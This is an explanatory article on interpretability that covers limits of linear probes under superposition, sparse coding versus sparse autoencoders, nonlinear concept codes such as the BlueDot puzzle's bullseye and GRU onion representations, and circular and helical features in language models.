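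One interfering pair does little harm, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) concepts and find such a pair in each. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then guarantees enough pairs that at least one probe has 2k concepts that each interfere with it by more than ε/k. At least k of these push the probe's reading in the same direction. If those k are active together, the error exceeds ε and the probe fails.

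The pentagon example uses yes/no concepts read with a threshold, so a reading can be inaccurate as long as it falls on the correct side. Garg and colleagues proved nearly the same lower bound for this case, so needing only a yes or no answer barely lowers the requirement in the worst case.

Suppose a model stores a million concepts, with 100 active at once. The formula for nonlinear decoding gives 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions, while the lower bound for linear decoding is (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000), or about 20,000. Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions, falls between the two.

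These figures leave out the constants, which can be large. With ε = 0.5, the random construction in the proof would take about 2.2 million dimensions, more than giving each concept its own dimension. The lower bound for graded strengths also doesn't apply here, because its conditions would require a tolerance above 2.2 at these values of m and k. The formulas are more useful for seeing how the required number of dimensions grows with k than for judging whether a particular model is wide enough.

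### Worst cases and typical cases

The k² is the price of a guarantee that covers every combination, including the unlucky ones in which k small overlaps all push the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks what happens if we fix the set of active concepts and draw the directions at random. Positive and negative overlaps then mostly cancel. Without noise, all readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

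d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This grows with k rather than k². For a million concepts with 100 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, it comes to about 15,000 dimensions.

Reading a single concept is much easier than reading a million at once. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), the interference on one probe is typically of order √(k/d), where k is the number of active concepts and d is the number of dimensions. With random directions in 2,304 dimensions and 100 concepts active at strength 1, that is about 0.21. A threshold of 0.5 is then 2.4 standard deviations from the correct readings of 0 and 1, so a probe for one concept is wrong on about 0.8 per cent of inputs. A million such probes would give about 8,000 false positives on every activation, with only 100 concepts present. A researcher probing for one concept may never notice this problem, but a sparse autoencoder's encoder has to read all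 of its latents at once.

Interference also depends on which concepts occur together. Suppose that in the pentagon concept 1 never appears with 3 or 4. The first coordinate is then at least 1 when concept 1 is present and at most 0.618 when it is absent, so a probe that applies a threshold of 0.8 to this coordinate detects concept 1 perfectly.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure interference between two latents by multiplying the overlap of their decoder directions by how often the two fire together and by the average product of their values when they do. In several kinds of SAE trained on the small open model Pythia-160M, squared overlap rose during training while squared interference fell from its peak. The SAEs seem to have reduced overlap mainly between latents that fire together. This is evidence about the directions SAEs learn,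 which may not be the directions the model uses.

A probe that relies on such patterns in the data is fragile. If a text combines concepts 1 and 3, the first coordinate is 0.191, so the probe with a threshold of 0.8 misses concept 1. The training data could not have revealed this error because it contains no such text.

### Testing new combinations

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They mixed between 50 and 10,000 concepts into a smaller number of dimensions, usually with ten active at once at strengths between 0 and 1. The task was to decide whether concept 1 was stronger than 0.5. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the second half in the test data.

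They compared linear probes and SAEs with sparse coding, which finds the strengths z for each activation x by minimising

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

where D is the dictionary, the matrix whose columns are the concept directions. This is close to the loss that trains a standard SAE. The difference lies in how the strengths are found. An SAE's encoder is amortised, which means that training produces one fixed formula and the encoder applies it in a single step to every activation. Sparse coding does per-input inference, solving the problem afresh each time.

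The algorithm they used, FISTA, starts with all strengths at zero. In each round it rebuilds the activation from the current strengths, adjusts them to reduce the error, and pulls each one slightly towards zero. A typical run takes 100 to 300 rounds. Unlike a one-step encoder, FISTA can drop a concept in a later round if another explains the same part of the activation better. But it needs enough dimensions. In the pentagon, it would return concept 1 at a strength of about 0.6 for {2, 5}, because that explanation has the smaller total strength.

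With the true dictionary, FISTA classified about 97 per cent of the new combinations correctly at every size. This "oracle" result shows that the activations contained the information. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, the linear probe reached 68 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Every SAE did worse than the probe. DL-FISTA, which uses FISTA with a dictionary learned from the data, reached 88 per cent.

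DL-FISTA lost that advantage as the problem grew, and with 10,000 concepts the linear probe overtook it on the classification task. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also measured how well each method recovered all the concepts, by averaging the correlation between each concept's true strength and its best match among the method's outputs. For DL-FISTA, this average fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts. Per-input inference needs a good dictionary to detect concepts that a linear probe can't.

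### The dictionary or the encoder?

An SAE can fail because its one-step encoder picks the wrong latents or because its decoder directions are wrong. To test which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery should have improved greatly if the encoder were the main problem, but for most SAEs it stayed at correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for DL-FISTA on the same data. Correcting the lengths of the decoder vectors did not help either, so the error lay in their directions.

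Top-K SAEs were an exception with 100 concepts, where their decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. With 5,000 concepts and ten active, they still activated about ten latents, but only 3 per cent of those were correct. DL-FISTA did not find the right directions at that size either, which is why Barin-Pacela and colleagues now regard learning large dictionaries as the main open problem.

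In the abstract of the conference version, published in August 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed the failures to amortisation, that is, to the encoder, and reported that per-input inference helped substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. The October 2026 revision reverses this, and the swap experiment supports the later view. The encoder does contribute to the failures, though. With 5,000 concepts and a better-tuned penalty, FISTA raised the correlation for some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4. The true dictionary gave about 0.95, so most of the gap remained.

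The swap also leaves open whether a weak encoder is part of the reason the dictionary is poor, since an SAE learns the two together. Vompa's experiments on the language model Qwen3-4B give mixed evidence on this. When Vompa replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions, the model's prediction loss increased by 0.100 for a one-step Top-K SAE and by 0.041 for an SAE trained with matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. Vompa's own iterative encoder did no better than the one-step version, with increases between 0.098 and 0.132. More steps do not help by themselves, and the best method seems to depend on how the strengths in a given model are distributed.

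### What changes in a real model

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran DL-FISTA on two language models, using eight text-classification datasets with topics such as occupations, product reviews and news categories. The table shows mean test accuracy.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |

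DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets in Gemma-2-2B and the linear probe on six, but its average lead over the probe was only 0.17 percentage points in each model. That is little evidence that linear probes were missing much on these tasks. The test data contained the same kinds of text as the training data, with no combinations held out, so the results don't show whether the probes would fail on new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that tests this. The results do show that per-input sparse coding is practical at this scale, with 16,384 directions for Gemma-2-2B.

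The theory also assumes that concepts are independent, but related concepts in a language model may have similar directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". The two usually occur together, and when they do, the overlap strengthens both readings. In a text about Christmas in July, the overlap makes the readings less accurate. Vompa's theorem uses random directions, which leave out both effects, so a probe may do better than the theorem suggests on familiar text and worse on unusual text.

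Nonlinear decoding works only if different sparse combinations of concepts produce different activations, and well-separated directions don't guarantee that. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120° apart. If all three concepts are equally active, their directions add to zero, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an activation with no concepts. The compressed-sensing theorem also assumes the dictionary is known, but researchers have to estimate it from activations. Shi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because a dictionary can reconstruct the activations accurately and still have the wrong directions.

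It is also unclear whether a language model would store a concept in this way. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applies a simple nonlinear function, so if no linear probe can read a concept reliably, no single neuron can either. Several layers together could do more. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do iterative sparse decoding much like FISTA's, so a model could in principle use concepts that neither a linear probe nor a standard SAE can read. Vompa calls the link between this theory and how language models work speculative.

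## What does a concept that no linear probe can read look like?

Every concept in the pentagon had its own direction, but linear probes failed because the other concepts interfered. A concept can also lack a direction of its own. The best-documented example is in the small text classifier from BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained the classifier to recognise eight yes/no concepts, one of which is nonlinear at one layer. Entrants had to find that concept and explain how the model stores it.

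### Two concepts on one axis

A toy example needs only one coordinate, x, which takes four equally likely values. Texts that mention a country lie in the middle, and texts that mention food lie on the right.

| Position x | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions food | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mentions a country | no | yes | yes | no |
| x² | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |

A linear probe reads food perfectly from the sign of x, but it can't rank texts by country. In two of the four possible pairings of a country position with a non-country position, the probe scores the country position higher, so its AUC is 0.5.

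Training doesn't help. If the probe starts with w = 0 and b = 0, it gives every position a probability of 0.5, so the four training steps (y − p)x are 1, −0.25, 0.25 and −1, which add up to zero. Because the problem is convex, a weight of zero is the best solution. The same happens in any number of dimensions when the two classes have the same mean activation, because the average training step for a probe that has zero weights and predicts the concept's overall frequency is proportional to the difference between the two means.

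The threshold rule "x is above −1" still does better than guessing, classifying three of the four positions correctly, but logistic regression doesn't find it. After squaring x, a single threshold classifies all four correctly, because x² is below 1 exactly when a country is present.

The toy example also violates the formula for linear representation. Adding a country moves x from −2 to −0.5 in a text without food, a change of +1.5, but from 2 to 0.5 in a text with food, a change of −1.5. No fixed vector can represent both changes. A sparse autoencoder could describe these activations well with one latent for each end of the axis, but neither latent would represent "country".

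### Finding the nonlinear concept

The puzzle's model starts with an existing sentence encoder, which turns a short text into 384 numbers. Five trained layers then turn these into eight probabilities: whether the text mentions a number, colour, food, country, person or body part, whether it is a question, and what its sentiment is. Entrants studied the second of these layers, where each text has an activation of 64 numbers after the ReLU.

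In a published solution, one entrant first trained a linear probe and a small MLP probe for each concept. Both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven concepts, but for country the linear probe's AUC was 0.487 and the MLP probe's was 0.987.

An MLP probe might have predicted "country" by combining other concepts, for example if the country label meant "food or a person, but not both". To check, the entrant compared the label with the AND, OR and XOR ("exactly one of the two") of every pair of other concepts. The best of these 63 combinations matched the country label on 51.2 per cent of texts, about as often as guessing would. This rules out simple combinations of two labels, but not combinations of three or more.

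The entrant next tried two simple codes based on distance. Assigning each activation to the nearer class mean, which should work if the texts about countries form a single cluster away from the rest, had an accuracy of 49.5 per cent. Country texts had shorter activations on average, and ranking texts by activation length worked better, with an AUC of 0.79. Distance evidently mattered, but more along some directions than others.

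### The eigenvalues of a quadratic probe

A quadratic probe can learn which directions matter. Its score is

s(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b,

where the symmetric matrix A holds a weight for every square and every product of two coordinates. To see what shape such a probe has learned, we can rewrite its quadratic part using the eigenvectors qᵢ of A, which are perpendicular axes, and their eigenvalues λᵢ:

xᵀAx = Σ λᵢ (qᵢ·x)²

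As the activation moves away from zero along an axis, in either direction, the score falls if that axis's eigenvalue is negative and rises if it is positive. The signs and relative sizes of the eigenvalues determine the shape.

| Eigenvalues | Example of a score | Where the answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| One negative, the rest zero | 1 − x₁² | Between two parallel planes |
| All negative | 1 − x₁² − x₂²/4 | Inside an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in more dimensions |
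| One positive, one negative | x₁x₂ | In two opposite corners |

The entrant fitted a quadratic probe to the activations' top eight principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and obtained an AUC of 0.973. The probe's eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and 0.70. The first is more than three times as large in magnitude as any other, so the "yes" region is roughly a slab between two planes. The first axis by itself still gave an AUC of 0.944. This supports the slab reading better than the eigenvalues alone, which could mislead because their sizes depend on how widely the activations spread along each axis.

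This axis was close to the food direction. Its cosine similarity with the linear probe for food was 0.87, and its similarity with every other concept's probe was at most 0.4 in absolute value. The squared projection onto the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. Food and country were almost independent in the data, with between 365 and 386 texts in each of the four combinations, so a correlation between them cannot explain this result. As in the toy example, which side of the middle a text falls on indicates food, and how far it is from the middle indicates country.

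*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to try a quadratic probe after a linear one. The coordinates of a model's final activations are partly arbitrary, which is why Park and colleagues had to choose a geometry. For the same reason, a family of probes should be able to give the same scores after any invertible linear change of coordinates or shift. Lee and Kondor proved that if such a family is also a vector space of functions with finitely many adjustable weights, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree one, so the next family is quadratic probes, of degree two. MLP probes of a fixed width fall outside the theorem because the sum of two generally requires a wider MLP. The argument about coordinates is exact only at the final layer, so it is only a guide for a middle layer like the puzzle's.

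Lee and Kondor tested probes on whether two hidden yes/no values were equal. A linear probe scored 50.1 per cent and a quadratic probe scored 100 per cent. They needed polynomials of up to degree eight for concepts that alternate between "yes" and "no" several times around a circle.

Quadratic probes also need many more weights. With 64 coordinates, a linear probe has 65 weights and a full quadratic probe has 2,145. With the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma-2-2B, the quadratic probe would have about 2.7 million. Lee and Kondor tested probes for subject–verb agreement in three Pythia models, using 60 scores as inputs, half computed at the subject and half at the verb. Linear probes had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.76, and full quadratic probes between 0.82 and 0.87. The full quadratic probes had nearly perfect AUCs on the training data, a sign of overfitting. A quadratic probe whose squared part was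 limited to one product of two weighted sums did best, with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96. The subjects and verbs came from different sentences, so the probe itself made the comparison, and the result doesn't show that the models stored agreement nonlinearly.

### A bullseye seen from the side

A second entrant described the representation of country as two-dimensional, after training probes that compressed the 64 numbers into one or two weighted sums and then predicted country from those with a small network. One sum gave an accuracy of 94.7 per cent and two gave 97.3 per cent, about the same as a nonlinear probe on all 64 numbers.

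In the plane of the two sums, country texts formed four clusters near the centre, and the other texts lay further out. Only the distance from the centre encoded country. The direction from the centre predicted food and sentiment with about 98 per cent accuracy each, but predicted country no better than guessing.

The two accounts are consistent, because a disc seen from the side looks like a segment in the middle of a line, which is what the first entrant found. The first entrant's eigenvalues also suggest a second dimension. The two largest in magnitude are both negative, so in the plane of their axes the boundary is an ellipse, about √(8.47/2.58) ≈ 1.8 times as long along the second axis as along the first. The short axis accounts for most of the performance, but the gain from 94.7 to 97.3 per cent suggests that the second axis also contributes.

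A third account, *solving the bluedot puzzle tais the velocity ring*, describes the code as an XOR of country with food, meaning that the direction in which a country moves the activation depends on whether the text mentions food. This is compatible with the first entrant's test of Boolean combinations, which showed that the country label doesn't follow from the other labels. In the toy, multiplying x by −1 for texts without food turns the positions into 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 2, and a linear probe can then read country. The same correction in the real model raised linear accuracy from 43 to 93 per cent.

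### Does the model use the distance?

A probe could find this pattern even if the later layers did not use it, so the second entrant changed activations and observed the output. Moving the activations of non-country texts towards the centre of the bullseye, while leaving the other 62 dimensions unchanged, switched the model's answer to "country" in 82.1 per cent of cases. Moving those of country texts outward switched the answer to "no country" in 99.2 per cent of cases. Each of the other seven answers changed in about 1 per cent of cases. When the entrant moved activations to points across the plane, the model answered "country" inside an ellipse around the centre and "no country" outside it.

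The probe might still have found a different plane from the one the model uses. To check, the entrant computed the gradient of the model's country output with respect to the activation, which is the direction of change that raises the output fastest. This requires no probe or labels. The gradients for all texts would lie along one line if the later layers read country as a weighted sum, whereas in a bullseye they point towards the centre from all sides. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3 per cent of the variation in the gradients. The plane they span overlapped with the probe's plane by 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes about 0.18, so the probe had found a tilted version of roughly the right plane.

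The entrant removed the plane by replacing every text's position in it with the average position. Accuracy on country fell to 50.1 per cent, which confirmed that the model needs the plane for country and has no other usable copy of that concept at this layer. The other concepts lost at most about two percentage points. A probe can also read food and sentiment from the plane, so their small losses imply that the model has other copies of both.

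### How the linear copy disappeared and came back

A linear probe could read country in the layers just before and after this one. The third account reports linear probe accuracies of 99, 43 and 96 per cent at the first three layers.

The ReLU at the second layer caused the drop. Just before it, a linear probe could still read country, almost entirely from 53 neurons whose values were negative for nearly every text. A probe on these neurons was 98.1 per cent accurate, compared with 47.6 per cent for a probe on the other 11. If one such neuron has the value −1 for texts about countries and −3 for all others, a threshold at −2 separates them, but ReLU turns both values into zero. The bullseye was present before the ReLU and remained after it. Classifying by distance from the centre was 93.1 per cent accurate before and 94.8 per cent accurate after.

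In the toy example, two neurons are enough to rebuild a linear copy of country. One computes ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x). Their sum is |x|, the distance from zero, which is 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 2 for the four positions, so a linear probe on the two neurons can read country. The model does much the same in two dimensions. Each of the 16 neurons in the next layer that matter most for country outputs zero on one side of a line across the plane, and its output grows with distance from the line on the other side. These outputs increase outward in different directions, so their sum approximates the distance from the centre. The lines are unevenly spaced, which makes the boundary an ellipse instead of a circle.

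A linear probe's failure is therefore evidence only about the layer it was trained on. Probing the neighbouring layers is an easy check, and in this case it would have found that country was linearly readable there.

This model shows that a network can learn such a code and use it accurately, but BlueDot built it as a puzzle, so we can't use it to estimate how often such codes occur. The second entrant suspects that BlueDot used adversarial training, which would have penalised the model whenever a linear probe could read country at that layer. Entrants also trained their own models with stranger codes, some of them with the same kind of penalty. More than a hundred people submitted correct solutions to the puzzle, but they knew in advance that one of eight labelled concepts was nonlinear, and at which layer.

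### A nonlinear code from ordinary training

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code based on magnitude in networks that nobody had trained to hide anything. The networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector, the state. Their task was to repeat, in order, up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks, with a state of 48 numbers, repeated 95 per cent of sequences without error, and those with 128 or more repeated essentially all of them.

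The small networks stored each token along the same direction wherever it appeared in the sequence, and used the length of the vector to record its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. They illustrate it with a simplified model in which each token's vector is 0.4 times as long as the one before. Suppose token a has the direction (1, 0) and token b has (0, 1). The sequence b, a, a then gives the state

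(0, 1) + 0.4 (1, 0) + 0.16 (1, 0) = (0.56, 1).

The largest component belongs to b, so the network outputs b first. It then receives b as its next input and subtracts b from the state, leaving (0.56, 0). The largest component now belongs to a, so the network outputs a and subtracts 0.4a. This leaves (0.16, 0), so it outputs the final a.

A linear probe can read the first token but not the second. Across the eight possible sequences of three tokens, the first coordinate is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56 when the second token is a, and 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16 when it is b. No threshold separates these sets, and the other coordinate adds no information because the two coordinates always sum to 1.56.

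In this simplified model, the state is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of token and position, so unlike the bullseye, it fits the formula for linear representation in a narrow sense. But the vectors for the same token at different positions are parallel, so a direction identifies the token but not its position. Lee and colleagues list the onion among the counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis.

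Csordás and colleagues reached this explanation after two simpler ones had failed. They first tested whether each position has its own linear subspace. They copied the supposed subspace from one sequence's state into another's and checked whether the right tokens changed in the output. They then tested subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, which worked in the larger networks but in only 1 per cent of cases in networks whose state had 48 or 64 numbers. Finally, they noticed that the small networks' gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state, closed gradually as the sequence went on. This led them to replace tokens in the onion code by subtracting the old token's vector and adding the new one's, both scaled by a learned factor for that position.

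The table shows the accuracy of these interventions and of three probes meant to recover the sequence from the state. The onion probe copies the peeling procedure.

| Numbers in the state | Swapping one position's subspace | Onion intervention | Linear probe | MLP probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% | 31% | 55% | 100% |
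| 256 | 18% | 91% | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

In the two smallest networks, the MLP probe did almost as badly as the linear one, although it had solved the puzzle easily. The onion probe recovered the information, so it was there, but the MLP probe predicted all the tokens at once instead of removing them one by one. A standard nonlinear probe can therefore also fail to find a concept that is present.

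The onion intervention is weaker evidence by itself, because it also worked in large networks that have linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think its learned scaling can imitate the way those networks' gates close. The case for the onion code in the small networks depends on both the failure of the linear methods and the success of the onion methods there. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the scaling parameters to prevent the intervention from learning the exponential pattern, accuracy in the 64-number network fell from 87 to 21 per cent.

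Lack of space partly explains this. Separate directions for 30 tokens in each of nine positions would take 270 directions in a state of 48 or 64 numbers, while the onion needs only 30. But the small state did not force a nonlinear code when the network had no easy way to peel the onion. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, which made peeling harder. With 64 numbers, these networks solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe recovered 89 per cent of their sequences.

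The onion representation suits tasks in which a network recalls items in a fixed order, because the network must remove the outer layers to reach the inner ones. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since a transformer also has to fit many concepts into a limited residual stream. They did not test this.

### Is magnitude a common code in language models?

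The simplest encoding that a linear probe can't read would use the length of the whole activation, but there is little sign of it in language models. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes did about equally well whether the activations kept their original lengths or were all rescaled to the same length. Probes given only the length did little better than guessing.

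An activation's length can also carry information. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), a probe identified a word's part of speech with 81.6 per cent accuracy from direction alone and 29.7 per cent from length alone, the latter 13 percentage points above the baseline. Yet changing the length damaged the model's handling of syntax more than changing the direction did, so length affects the computation even though a probe can predict little about part of speech from it.

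Both studies could have missed a bullseye. They tested the length of the whole activation, whereas a bullseye uses the distance from a centre within a small subspace, which may contribute little to the total length. They also studied concepts that linear probes could already read.

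## Which concepts in language models are more than a single direction?

The bullseye and the onion came from small, specially trained networks, but ordinary pretrained language models also represent some concepts in more than one dimension. The best-studied are cycles (weekdays and months) and quantities (numbers and the length of a line of text).

### Days and months on circles

A concept with two coordinates may really be two concepts. A place on a map has a latitude and a longitude, for example, and we can treat these separately. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore define when a concept is irreducible. They look for a rotation and shift of its coordinates that divides them into two groups, a and b, in either of these ways:

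- Separable. The two groups are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- Mixture. In some share of cases b is zero and only a varies, and these cases don't overlap with the rest. Dog breeds are like this if each has its own axis, because a text about a poodle has a zero on every other breed's axis.

A concept is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are either independent or never nonzero at the same time. Suppose the days of the week lie at equal steps around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). If the first coordinate is 0.62, the second can only be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't make them independent.

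Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close they come. The first is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other, across all rotations. The second is the largest share of activations that fits into a narrow band around a line. A concept is more likely to be irreducible if the first index is high and the second is low.

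Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible concepts by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time, and scoring the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the circles for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. Few of the other high-scoring groups had a clear interpretation. The researchers don't know whether such concepts are rare or their method misses them.

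They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right even though it has the circles too, so having them is not enough for calendar arithmetic.

For the intervention, they trained two weighted sums to predict the cosine and sine of each day's position on the circle. They then moved the activation at the word "Monday", for example, to Friday's position, and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts. This removed any information outside the plane that the model might have needed. In the early layers of both models, the edit shifted the answer towards the one for Friday almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In Mistral, moving the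 activation to points all over the plane showed that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as C B(a), where C is a fitted matrix and

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

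The first entry places the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them on a circle, which they go around once every T steps. A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalized helix. The numbers 27 and 37 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but different positions on the line and on the circle with period 100.

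Circles let a model add numbers by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. To find the last digit of 27 + 38, we add 7 × 36° = 252° and 8 × 36° = 288°. The total is 540°, which is the same angle as 180°, the position of 5. The other circles narrow the answer down to 65.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running a model on a sum, replacing the activation at the first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number, and measuring how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real activation, 6.13 with the same number of principal components and 3.09 with a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

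The helix did worse than principal components on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably leaves out some of what the models represent about numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles. They suggest the models use circles because a number's position along the line is too noisy for exact answers, much as people calculate with digits instead of slide rules.

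### Counting characters in a line

Much of the text that language models train on has a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to count the characters so far, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. In one of the paper's prompts, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the sentence should continue with "aluminum." Only eight characters remain, too few for the word and the space before it, so the model has to start a new line.

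A linear probe on the activations after the first layers predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of its variance. A linear probe can still work because a curve can advance steadily in one direction while it twists in others, as a helix does along its axis. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation in these six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line of text.

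The model compares the count with the line width by rotating the curve. An attention head decides how much the current token draws on each earlier token. It multiplies the two activations by learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results. The current token carries the character count i, and the token for the previous line break carries the width k of the line it ended. As a simplified example, put the count at the angle 2i° on a circle and the width at 2k°. If the matrices rotate the count forward by 10°, the dot product is

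cos(2k° − 2i° − 10°) = cos(2(k − i − 5)°).

The dot product between the representations of the character count and the line width is largest when five characters remain, whether the lines are 50 or 120 characters wide. If the count i and the width k were each represented along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, so it would grow with either number and have no peak near the end of the line.

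The real heads rotate the more complicated curve in a similar way. Before the rotation, the probe vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, the vector for each count almost coincides with the vector for a slightly larger width. One head responds about equally when 5 or 17 characters remain, so it can't measure the distance to the end of the line by itself. The model adds the outputs of several heads that rotate the curve by different amounts, and their sum distinguishes all the distances in this range.

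In the late layers, the number of characters remaining on the line, r, and the length of the next word, n, vary in nearly perpendicular directions. The word fits when r − n ≥ 0. If 8 characters remain and the next word has 10, r − n is −2, so the model should break the line. This decision requires only a weighted sum and a threshold, although the model needed curves and rotations to set it up. Gurnee and colleagues derived a flat boundary from average activations, and it predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91.

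Curves also help the model tell similar counts apart. If 150 counts lay along a line with enough space between them to withstand noise, the largest would need a very long activation vector. A curve in several dimensions can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors about the same length.

### Where the shapes come from

The text that models learn from partly explains why they represent the months as a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that this is enough to produce a circle in simple word-vector models, which learn only from how often words occur together.

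Four seasons are enough to show why. Suppose the association between two season names is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix of associations is

[1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4]
[0.4, 1, 0.4, 0.1]
[0.1, 0.4, 1, 0.4]
[0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 1]

A word-vector model learns the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. One eigenvector gives every season the same value, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 0.9. Used as coordinates, they place winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle. The last eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only 0.3 and adds a small offset that alternates in sign from one season to the next.

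Longer cycles work the same way, with cosines and sines as the eigenvectors. A sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, gives an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. The circle of months survived in word vectors of moderate size even when they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the time of year, since the months' associations with those words still contain the cycle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and derives the circle of fifths for musical chords.

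Co-occurrence can't explain every circle, however, because small networks trained on modular addition arrange numbers in circles although no two numbers appear together more often than any others. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of concept. A presence-coding concept is a yes/no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a text contains the word "December". Such concepts form a circle if they are correlated in a cycle and the network has too few dimensions to make them all perpendicular. In autoencoders trained to compress lists of the words in a text, the circle of months disappeared when the compressed version had enough dimensions to make the months perpendicular.

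A value-coding concept is a number that a weighted sum of activations can recover, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. The network represents the number because a calculation requires it, and a shape appears when we plot several such numbers together. One experiment trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities occurred twice, so the data contained no correlations to copy, yet a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy was 98 per cent with the original city vectors, 93 per cent when everything except the coordinates was removed from them, and 22 per cent when only the coordinates were removed.

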